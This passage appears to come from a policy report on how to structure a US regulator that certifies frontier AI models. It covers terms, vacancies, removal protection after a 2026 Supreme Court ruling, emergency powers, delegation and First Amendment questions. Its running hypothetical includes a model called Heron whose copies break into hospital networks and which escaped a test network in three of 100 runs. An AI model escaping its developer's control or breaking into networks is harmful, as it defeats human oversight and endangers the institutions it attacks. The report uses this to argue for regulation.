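A hostile Senate could do more damage than a resignation. The NRC needs three members to act, and its statute does not let members stay on after their terms expire. Under the same rules, if the Senate confirmed nobody from 2029 onwards, the AI commission would be down to two members in July 2031 and could approve nothing. A bill from the 104th U.S. Congress (1995–1996) avoided this problem by letting members of a proposed board serve until their successors took office. That keeps a quorum, but it gives a President who likes a member whose term has expired a reason never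 to nominate a successor.

Longer terms slow turnover. If every member serves a full term, the number of seats that open in four years is four times the number of members divided by the term length in years. For the NRC, that is four seats. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a President would fill only two seats in four years. In practice, Presidents usually fill more because many governors leave early.

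### Three rules that people call term limits

An official whose fixed term is renewable has a reason to please the President as the term nears its end. For example, the head of the AI certifier might have four months left when she has to decide whether to certify a model that the President has praised in public. If she refuses, she can expect not to be reappointed. Her staff can expect this too, and may write their advice with it in mind.

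A ban on reappointment removes that incentive, but the head will then be looking for work while she still has power over the companies most likely to hire her. Such moves have been common at the FAA. After her five years, Marion Blakey became president of the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers she had regulated, and later ran the American arm of Rolls-Royce, the engine maker. Babbitt joined Southwest Airlines. Neither move is evidence of a favour, and neither resulted from a ban, because the law allowed both of them a second term. But a ban would require every head of the certifier to choose what to do next after a single term.

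Some renewal is possible under a cap on total service. EASA's director, for example, may serve two terms totalling at most ten years. The director therefore needs the goodwill of the Commission and the member countries until the term is renewed, but not afterwards. EASA's first two directors, Patrick Goudou and Patrick Ky, both served the full ten years, far longer than any FAA Administrator.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at American nuclear weapons sites, limits reappointment more strictly. Under the U.S. Code, its members serve five-year terms and may have a second only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years after their first term began. This allows someone who arrives halfway through a predecessor's term to stay long enough to gain useful experience, while preventing anyone from serving two full terms.

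The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, has one of the most secure posts in Washington. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the President nominates one and the Senate confirms. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty. No President can serve more than ten years, so a Comptroller General who completes the term works under at least two.

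Four people became US Comptroller General between 1966 and 2010. Elmer Staats, Charles Bowsher and Gene Dodaro served their full 15-year terms, and David Walker left after more than nine years. But it took two years to confirm Bowsher's successor and nearly three to confirm Walker's.

A 15-year term would be long for the head of an AI certifier, because the field changes so quickly. Dodaro's term as Comptroller General began in December 2010, before anyone had built a large language model, and an AI expert appointed that month would have had to relearn the field several times. A bad choice would also last for 15 years. A certifier could do more harm than the Comptroller General, who only reports on what others have done, because it could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one be sold.

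### Evidence on appointees, vacancies and independence

The best-known evidence on political appointees is a 2007 study by the political scientist David Lewis, which compared federal programmes run by appointees with those run by career civil servants. It used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office under President George W. Bush rated programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Programmes run by appointees scored lower. Appointees had more education and more experience of managing private organisations, but neither was associated with higher scores. Career managers had worked longer in the same bureau and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with higher scores.

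Presidents do not assign managers at random, so some appointees may have gone to programmes that were already in trouble. Budget officials also gave the grades, and a programme can plan and report well without making anybody safer. Most importantly, Lewis compared managers of individual programmes, who rank well below the head of a large agency, so his findings are of little help in deciding whether the President should choose the head of an AI certifier. They do support having a career official sign Heron's certificate, as an FAA manager in Renton did for the 787's battery conditions.

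Researchers have counted vacancies better than they have measured their effects. In 2009 the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell used federal personnel records to estimate that senior posts requiring Senate confirmation had no confirmed holder 15 to 25% of the time from the Carter to the George W. Bush administrations. The FAA's 23% is within that range and the FDA's 28% is slightly above it.

In 2021, the political scientist Christina Kinane published a study of posts in the executive departments over several presidencies. She found that Presidents sometimes leave posts empty on purpose, especially where they want the government to do less. This makes it hard to measure the harm that vacancies cause. If an agency with an acting head issues fewer rules, the vacancy may be responsible, or the President may have left the post empty because he wanted fewer rules.

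A career deputy who becomes acting head may run the agency better than an outsider in her first year, because she already knows it. But she has no fixed term, and the President can replace her without waiting for the Senate. If she hopes for the permanent job, her decisions as acting head can affect her chances of getting it.

In a 2007 study of 16 western European regulators, Martino Maggetti compared their legal independence, including their heads' terms and protection from dismissal, with a survey-based measure of how independent they were in practice. He found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and experts' opinions of an agency's independence may partly reflect its reputation.

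Central banks provide a larger sample and a clearer outcome. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the laws of 72 countries on central bank independence, again counting the governor's term and the rules on dismissal. Industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence had lower inflation. In developing countries the law made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. The law apparently mattered only where governments followed it. Even there, it may not have caused the low inflation, because countries that dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and independent central banks.

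Nobody can run the same test on an AI certifier, because there is no monthly statistic for disasters that did not happen. Still, the central bank results are a reason to judge officials' protection by how long they stay in office as well as by their legal protections. By that standard, the FAA's five-year terms have given it less independence than their length suggests.

### Should the agency stand apart from the government?

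In January 2019 seven former FDA Commissioners, who had served Presidents of both parties, jointly argued in *Health Affairs* that the agency should be taken out of the health department. They complained that officials above the FDA could delay or change its decisions for political reasons, and that layers of review slowed it down. Pink Sheet's *Three Decades of FDA Commissioners* reports that former Commissioners had also spoken at a public panel about pressure from their superiors.

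Former FDA Commissioners' experience is valuable because outsiders rarely see the pressure a Health Secretary puts on the agency. The dispute over Plan B, the emergency contraceptive, was unusual because Health Secretary Sebelius and Commissioner Hamburg both explained their positions publicly. But agency heads are likely to overestimate how often their superiors were wrong, and a former Commissioner has little reason to recall a case in which the Secretary corrected a mistake.

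Opponents of independence reply that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for what a regulator does. Voters cannot remove a Commissioner, but they can vote against the President who appointed the Commissioner. Some of the agency's decisions also involve more than science. For example, whether 12-year-olds should be able to buy a contraceptive without seeing a doctor depends partly on what people think parents are entitled to know. If an independent agency is too cautious for years, patients waiting for a drug cannot complain to anyone with the power to change its decisions. An agency outside the department would also have no cabinet member to defend its budget.

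The Environmental Protection Agency is independent in the sense that it sits outside every cabinet department, but the President can dismiss its head at will. Moving the FDA out of the health department in the same way would have stopped Sebelius from overruling Hamburg, but President Obama could still have replaced Hamburg. The FAA has almost the reverse arrangement, since it sits inside a department whose Secretary cannot overrule a certificate. Copying the FAA's arrangement for an AI certifier would meet the Commissioners' main complaint and leave general policy with elected politicians and their appointees.

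### Decisions within days

A commission's shared authority is a weakness in an emergency, as the NRC discovered in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The five commissioners had equal authority, and the law did not let them delegate their emergency powers to one member. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the NRC's chairman and the other commissioners were unsure of their roles. A study paid for by the NRC found that office directors ran "independent fiefdoms", with nobody clearly in charge of them.

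Under President Carter's 1980 reorganization plan, the full Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept control of policy, rules and decisions in individual cases. In an emergency at a particular site, the chairman can issue orders alone or delegate that power to another commissioner or to the staff. The chairman must follow the commission's existing policies, keep the other members informed as far as possible, and give them a full report afterwards. The plan also lets any employee who believes that someone is neglecting a critical safety problem go directly to the commissioners.

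Suppose Heron is on sale, and Aldgate reports on a Friday evening that copies of it are breaking into hospital networks. A single head could sign an order that night. A commission without Carter's arrangement would have to find at least three members and agree on a text. American open-meetings law normally requires a week's notice, though a majority can vote to meet sooner. The commission could probably act by Saturday if all its members agreed, but Heron would keep running if they split two against two.

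A regulator with a single head acts quickly only if that person is willing to act. After the second crash of a 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and EASA the day after that. The FAA, which also has a single head, waited until 13 March and said until then that it had no basis for an order. A commission could hardly have been much slower, although the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, reasonably wanted data linking the two crashes.

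The NRC's arrangement suits an AI certifier fairly well, but Carter's plan sets no date by which the full commission must confirm or lift the chairman's order. This matters little for a reactor, because a reactor emergency has a recognizable end. But Aldgate could lose its customers while waiting for someone to declare Heron safe again. A two-week limit, after which the order lapsed unless a majority renewed it, would force a decision.

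The chairman's position is more troubling because the President chooses which commissioner chairs the NRC and can change that choice at any time. The emergency powers therefore belong to the member with the least security. If the President wanted Heron to stay on sale, he could name a different chairman on Friday night without dismissing anyone from the commission. A statute could make this harder by giving the chairmanship a fixed term too, or by letting any three members issue an emergency order when the chairman refuses.

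Approving a new model is rarely so urgent. If the certifier has 60 or 90 days to examine Heron, five members have time to read the evidence and argue about it. A member who dissents can publish her reasons, whereas a single head could keep her doubts to herself.

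## What limits does the US Constitution set on appointing and removing a regulator's head?

Congress can no longer be sure it can protect the head of a certifier from dismissal by the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving any of the reasons the law required. The Constitution also restricts who may appoint such an official, and a mistake in drafting the appointment rules could let a company overturn the certifier's decisions.

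### Who may appoint the official who signs?

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers. The clause does not cover ordinary employees. Anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority under federal law is either a principal or an inferior officer, and an official who can keep Heron off the market clearly has such authority.

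The Constitution does not define "inferior officer." In Edmond v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court considered whether judges on a Coast Guard appeals court, whom the Transportation Secretary had appointed, were inferior officers. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an officer is inferior if someone appointed by the President with the Senate's consent directs and supervises her work at some level. The judges met this test because the department's general counsel could take them off cases without giving a reason and a higher military court could reverse their decisions.

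In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the appointment of patent judges in the Commerce Department failed the same test. The Commerce Secretary appointed these judges, who could cancel a patent without review by anyone above them in the executive branch. Arthrex, a maker of surgical devices, had lost a patent this way. Five justices held that only a Senate-confirmed officer could have such final power. The Court kept the judges in their posts but let the Senate-confirmed director of the Patent Office review their decisions, though the director does not have to review every one.

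Suppose Congress creates a chief examiner in the Commerce Department who can refuse to approve Heron's release. Whether her appointment is valid depends mainly on what the Secretary can do about a refusal.

| Who appoints the examiner | Can the Secretary reverse her refusal? | Is the appointment valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary | No | No |
| Commerce Secretary | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce Secretary | No, but the Secretary can dismiss her at any time | Unsettled; the Court left this open in Arthrex |
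| President, with Senate consent | No | Yes |

The Transportation Secretary cannot overrule the FAA Administrator on an aircraft certificate, which is lawful because the Senate confirms the Administrator. Congress could not give the same final say to an official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, such as the Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act. If it did, Aldgate could challenge a refusal in court, and the judges would probably follow Arthrex and let a Senate-confirmed officer review the decision. In the Commerce Department that officer could well be the Secretary, which would defeat the provision meant to keep the Secretary out of Heron's case.

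General statutory language about independence does not prevent removal at will. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, recommends medical screenings that insurers must cover without charge. The statute requires its members to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". In Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025), six justices held that the Health Secretary could still dismiss the members at will and block their recommendations. The members were therefore inferior officers, and their appointments were valid. Within two weeks, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed the panel's next meeting.

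### From a postmaster to a commissioner

The Constitution provides for impeachment but sets no other rules for removing officials, so the rules on dismissal come mostly from court cases.

| Case | Official | Limit on dismissal | Ruling on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers (1926) | Postmaster in Portland, Oregon | The Senate had to consent | Invalid |
| Humphrey's Executor (1935) | FTC commissioner | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Valid |
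| Free Enterprise Fund (2010) | Members of a board overseeing auditors | Two layers: stated causes for the board, and for the commissioners above it | Invalid |
| Seila Law (2020) | Sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Stated causes | Invalid |
| Collins (2021) | Sole director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Stated causes | Invalid |
| Slaughter (2026) | FTC commissioner | The same as in 1935 | Invalid |

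In Myers, Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a President cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove people for whom he can no longer be responsible. Nine years later the Court unanimously made an exception, after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who was obstructing his economic programme. The justices described the commission's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive, and therefore let Congress restrict the President's power to remove its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts at first applied the exception broadly to boards with several members, of which Congress created dozens.

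The next three cases in the table narrowed the exception but did not end it. In Seila Law, Chief Justice John Roberts even suggested that Congress could fix the problem with the consumer bureau by turning it into a commission. So until this June, the obvious design for an independent AI certifier was a five-member commission.

In Collins, shareholders in two mortgage companies persuaded the Court that the housing agency's director was unlawfully protected from dismissal, but the Court refused to cancel the agency's decisions for that reason alone. Because the directors had held their posts lawfully, the shareholders had to show that the protection itself had harmed them. If the Commerce Secretary wrongly appointed Heron's examiner, Aldgate could probably get a fresh decision from someone validly appointed. If the examiner merely had too much protection, Aldgate would need evidence of harm,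 such as proof that the President had wanted to dismiss her over such decisions but believed he couldn't.

### What the Court decided in Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Lower courts ordered the government to let Slaughter return to work, citing Humphrey's Executor (1935), but the Supreme Court suspended that order and then ruled against her.

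Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues on the government's behalf, all of which is executive power. He wrote that an agency that enforces a law against private parties exercises such power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". It made no difference that the FTC has several members. An AI certifier would write standards and decide whether Heron met them, so the president could very probably dismiss its members at will too.

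The majority left three possible exceptions. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not the part that discusses them.

The Federal Reserve has the best claim to independence from the president. Roberts pointed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control in the country's early decades. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could keep her job while her case continued (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, resting on the administration's failure to let her answer the accusations against her. HR Dive, a trade publication, adds that the Court relied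 on a long tradition of independent monetary policy.

AI testing has no comparable history. The closest early parallel may be steamboat inspection, for which an 1838 law had federal judges appoint the inspectors. But that law came half a century after the founding, and it is a precedent for who may appoint inspectors, not for protecting them from dismissal.

Specialised courts such as the Tax Court may also keep their protection from removal, though Roberts expressly left that question for another case. A tribunal that only heard developers' appeals would be closer to such a court than the certifier would be. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor doubted that the exception fits the majority's reasoning, because the Court treats these bodies' decisions as executive too.

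The remaining exception is for bodies with no executive power. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with "investigative and informative" powers, which can help Congress to legislate. So an office attached to Congress, whose head was as hard to remove as the Comptroller General, could test Heron and publish the results, while a certifier under the President decided whether it could be released. The testing office could not refuse a certificate, because the Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official whom it can remove. It is less clear whether the office could force Aldgate to hand over Heron for tests.

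### Terms, parties and quorums after the ruling

Fixed terms are still lawful. Roberts accepted that Congress may limit how long an officer serves, as long as the President can dismiss her sooner. Limits on how many commissioners can come from one party are also still law, but Texas Public Radio reports that the ruling effectively ends the requirement of a bipartisan FTC. Sotomayor explained that a President can evade the limit by dismissing every commissioner from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two of its five members left, both Republicans.

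In the earlier example of a five-member certifier, the President from Party B had to wait about 17 months for a majority. He could now dismiss all three Party A members on his first day. If the statute required three members for a quorum, however, the two remaining Party B members could decide nothing until the Senate confirmed a third. The new member could also be from Party B without breaching the party limit.

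The National Labor Relations Board has such a quorum rule. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, the board fell to two members, one short of its quorum, and it decided no cases until the Senate confirmed replacements in December. The FTC, which counts its quorum from the members in office, kept working with two. But a quorum rule discourages dismissals only if the President needs the agency to act. Under approval regulation, a certifier without a quorum would keep every new model off the market, and developers would press the President to fill the seats. If the certifier could only issue emergency orders, losing its quorum would leave dangerous models on sale, which might suit a President who disliked the orders.

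If Congress included removal protection anyway, the Supreme Court would probably strike down only the protection and keep the agency, as it usually does. The certifier would then have all its powers and a head whom the President could dismiss. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known their removal protection would be struck down. When creating a new agency, Congress can settle that question in advance by naming powers that lapse if a court removes the protection.

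### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson by email on 13 June 2025 without giving a reason. Trump had first appointed him in 2020, and President Biden later made him chairman and gave him a second term. The White House said that organisations work better when their leaders work towards the same goals. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law and precedent.

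Three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had let the dismissals of Wilcox and another official stand while their cases continued. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* points out that this order did not overrule the 1935 case. In practice, the President could therefore dismiss commissioners a year before the Court said he was entitled to.

Trump had also just ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. No public evidence ties Hanson's removal to a particular reactor. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, which left the NRC with three members, the minimum for a quorum. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Its commissioners are still protected by statute, but a court would be unlikely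 to enforce that protection. A member who doubts that a reactor is safe now has to consider whether she will be fired for saying so.

### Acting heads

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a President fill a Senate-confirmed post temporarily without a Senate vote. The deputy normally takes over, but the President can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. In November 2018, Trump made Matthew Whitaker, the Attorney General's chief of staff, acting Attorney General instead of the Senate-confirmed deputy. A President could also put the Senate-confirmed head of a trade office in charge of an AI certifier for the usual 210 days or longer.

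The Act applies when an officer dies, resigns or is otherwise unable to serve, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers dismissals. In most cases, a nominee for the permanent post cannot serve as acting head unless they were already the deputy. The Supreme Court accepted in 1898 that a person without Senate confirmation can do a principal officer's work for a limited time, but it has never defined how long that can be.

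Agencies can avoid even these limits by delegating. The Act cancels an improperly appointed official's decisions only where the law reserves them to the head of the agency, and most agency heads can delegate most of their powers. The company in Arthrex asked for the review that the Court's ruling had just made possible. The Patent Office had no confirmed director at the time, so the Commissioner for Patents, who had no Senate confirmation and was not formally the acting director, decided the request and refused it. An appeals court upheld this in 2022.

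Congress could close the gap by letting only the head of the AI certifier sign certificates, but then a vacancy would stop all certification. Reserving only the power to overrule the examiners would be better. Staff could then certify Heron during a vacancy, but only a confirmed head, or an acting head who met the Act's conditions, could release a model that had failed its tests.

A commission is harder to fill this way, because the Act does not allow acting members on commissions that run independent agencies. This exclusion might not cover a commission inside the Commerce Department. Congress wrote a separate exclusion for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which is inside the Energy Department, and it could do the same for an AI commission.

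### What can replace removal protection?

Taft suggested in Myers that Congress may assign to an officer some decisions whose result the President cannot properly dictate, although he may later dismiss her for how she decided. If that is still good law, the President cannot certify Heron himself and has to find someone willing to sign. In 1973, President Nixon lost his Attorney General and the deputy in one evening before the next official in line agreed to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The substitutes for removal protection similarly make dismissing an official or ignoring her evidence more difficult or more visible.

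Qualifications are the oldest of these substitutes. The Court accepted them in principle in Myers but has not settled how strict they may be. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management, and President George W. Bush objected that this restricted his choice too much. The requirement does not cover temporary chiefs, so David Richardson was able to lead the agency in 2025 with no background in managing disasters. A statute for an AI certifier would need to apply its qualifications to temporary chiefs as well.

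Requiring advance notice has worked poorly in practice. A President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either. A federal judge found in September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule itself may now be open to challenge, since the majority rejected the argument by Slaughter's lawyers that Congress could reasonably require a President to follow "certain processes" before a dismissal. A duty to explain a dismissal within ten days afterwards would be legally safer, since it would not delay the dismissal.

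Civil-service protection covers the people who would test Heron. Since 1886 the Court has allowed Congress to protect inferior officers appointed by a department head from removal, and it left that precedent in place in *Slaughter*. But Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to agency heads, and the government did not deny that its logic also applied to lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

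The administration has reduced this protection in other ways too. Civil-service law exempts policy-making posts from the usual limits on dismissal, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule extends the exemption to tens of thousands more posts. The exemption arguably covers an employee who proposes the 1% limit, though not a technician who measures Heron's breakout rate. Congress could specify in the statute whether each job counts as policy-making. A new certifier's hires from outside government would also start on probation, with few rights of appeal, while they judged its first models.

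Publishing the staff's findings does not restrict dismissal, so *Slaughter* gives a President little ground for objecting to it. Publication works through political pressure, and it has worked before, in the dispute over the Plan B contraceptive. The administration could reportedly stop CAISI from publishing its assessments in June because no law required it to publish them. A certifier with a legal duty to release its test results ten days before each decision would be harder to silence. The certifier would need to withhold details that could help an attacker, and officials might stretch that exception to hide an embarrassing result.

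Courts have most thoroughly tested the duty to give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 when it rejected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. It found that he had invented the reason, and the question never appeared. If a President dismissed the certifier's head for refusing to certify Heron, her successor would still have to explain why the same test results now justified a certificate.

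This safeguard is weaker for frontier science. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge. Many findings about Heron would be of that kind, so a judge is more likely to catch an official who invents a reason than one who relies on a poor test.

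## How much power can a legislature hand to the certifier?

If Aldgate sues over a decision on Heron, the judge will first have to decide whether Congress gave the certifier the power to make it. The table lists the possible powers from weakest to strongest, each with an American regulator that already has a similar power.

| Power | What it would mean for Aldgate | Regulator with a similar power | Procedure |
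|---|---|---|---|
| Publish guidance | Advice on testing, which Aldgate may ignore | FDA | Usually publishes a draft and takes comments |
| Demand information | Aldgate hands over Heron's test results | FTC | Company can ask to narrow the order; the FTC needs a court to enforce it |
| Enter and test | Examiners run their own tests on Heron | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Needs a warrant if the employer refuses entry |
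| Set binding standards | A 1% limit on breakouts for every frontier model | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Publishes a draft, takes comments, explains the final rule |
| Attach conditions | Only supervised security firms may use Heron | FDA | Must find that the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks |
| Refuse approval | Heron stays off the market | FDA | Must offer a hearing; company can go to an appeals court |
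| Suspend | Heron goes off sale during an investigation | FAA | Can act at once in an emergency; holder can appeal to a separate board |
| Revoke | Heron loses its certificate for good | NRC | Must give written reasons and offer a hearing |
| Order training to stop | Aldgate halts Heron's training run | FDA, for trials of unapproved drugs | Can act by telephone; must explain in writing within 30 days |

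The FTC has already used its power to demand information from AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to explain their investments and partnerships.

The power to enter a laboratory is harder to grant. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four industries, including mining and firearms dealing, with such a long history of close supervision that inspectors may not need a warrant. AI is not one of them, so Aldgate could probably turn an examiner away until she returned with a warrant. She would not need evidence of wrongdoing to get one if the visit followed a neutral plan, such as testing every frontier model at the same stage.

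The FDA's power to halt a drug trial is the closest parallel to stopping a training run, because it applies before there is a product to approve. The FDA can usually point to a danger to the patients in the trial. A certifier would have to rely on tests of the copies that Aldgate saves during training, which may show only that Heron is becoming dangerous. But Aldgate can resume from the last saved copy, so the main effects of a short halt would be idle computers and lost time.

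### What does Congress have to spell out?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone, but Congress may leave details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how easily a statute can pass this test. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telephone companies to bring service to poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no maximum, and in early 2022 the charge was 25.2% of the revenue it applied to. A non-profit group argued that Congress had given the agency an unlimited power to tax.

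Six justices disagreed because, in their view, "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum: the statute defined whom the money was for and what kinds of service it could buy. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for them, rejected the idea that Congress must name a figure, because a law that let the agency collect up to $5 trillion would do so without setting any real limit. The Court also accepted that the agency could fund different services as technology changed, as long as it followed the statute's criteria. Congress could therefore let the certifier set and later revise the 1% limit on breakouts, if the statute made clear what the limit was meant to prevent.

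The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, according to a Harvard Law Review comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But Congress has to give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, and the Yale Journal on Regulation reports that all three main opinions in the case emphasize this. Three justices dissented. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, was more worried about broad powers for independent agencies. Kavanaugh's concern should matter less for a certifier now that *Slaughter* lets the President dismiss most agency heads.

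A certifier that relied on an old or general law would be more vulnerable to challenge under the major questions doctrine. Courts applying this doctrine expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not clearly authorize its plan to push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar power.

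*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the doctrine would certainly apply to approval regulation for AI and that Congress would have to pass a new law. It also examines the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to support an order on AI, but considers it a risky basis for keeping a model off the market because the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence.

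The major questions doctrine has become less certain. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts refused to exempt emergencies from the doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). But the majority split over whether the doctrine was needed, and three of the six relied on the statute's text. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) therefore calls the doctrine more tenuous. Anyone drafting a law on AI would still be unwise to count on a weaker doctrine, since the government lost under either approach.

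The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 could have tested these limits. It rested on export law that was not written with hosted AI models in mind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal authority plausible, but an essay for the Harvard Law Review objects that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to a model is an export. Anthropic did not sue, but a customer called Legion did because its engineers had lost their main development tool in the shutdown, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The department lifted the controls a week later.

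Even a new statute will contain ambiguous wording. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In Loper Bright (2024) the Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. The case concerned a law that let the government put observers on herring boats, which officials had read as also letting them charge the owners for the observers' wages. A certifier could have the same dispute with Aldgate if Congress let it place examiners inside laboratories without saying who pays them.

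Congress can still give an agency discretion, as long as it does so openly. Compare two possible grants of power to a certifier's director:

- **Vague:** "The Director shall take all measures necessary to make artificial intelligence safe."
- **Specific:** "No developer may release or internally use a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Director finds, under tests and limits that the Director sets by rule, that it is unlikely to escape the developer's control or to help anyone cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage."

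| Legal test | Vague grant | Specific grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Uncertain, because it sets a goal but hardly any boundary | Very likely passes |
| Major questions | Probably fails if the Director uses it to require approval | Passes, because Congress chose approval itself |
| Meaning of the words after Loper Bright | A judge decides what "necessary" and "safe" cover | The Director sets the tests and limits; a judge checks that she stayed within her authority |

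The specific grant also limits the Director. She could refuse to approve Heron, but she could not stop its training, because the sentence covers only release and internal use. She also could not act against a dangerous model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Mark and Scher think a statute need not list every measure, provided the measure clearly falls within the agency's authority. But for a step as drastic as halting a training run, Congress would be safer to authorize it explicitly.

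### Is a model speech?

Aldgate could also argue that keeping Heron off the market violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A rule that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that most prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department denied him permission to publish both the program and the paper describing it. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the program's source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* explains that the court then withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but never finished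 the rehearing because the government had loosened its rules. Another judge reached the opposite result in 1996, letting the State Department stop an engineer, Philip Karn, from exporting encryption code on a disk, although the department had allowed him to export a book containing the same code.

Model weights look more like Karn's disk than his book. In 2024 Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that the First Amendment should not protect weights. Mark and Scher agree about weights but expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. On this view, the certifier could more easily keep Aldgate from publishing Heron's weights than suppress a paper on how Aldgate trained Heron.

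In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) bases his case on a model's output instead of its weights. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and guardrails. Michel Paradis made a related case in Lawfare for strict scrutiny, which allows only restrictions narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), however, argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it.

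The argument from users' rights is hard to dismiss. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign governments sending it had no First Amendment rights. The argument from editorial control seems weaker when applied to Heron's behaviour. Heron broke out of a test network in three runs out of 100, and Aldgate did not choose that behaviour, although it may have chosen its guardrails.

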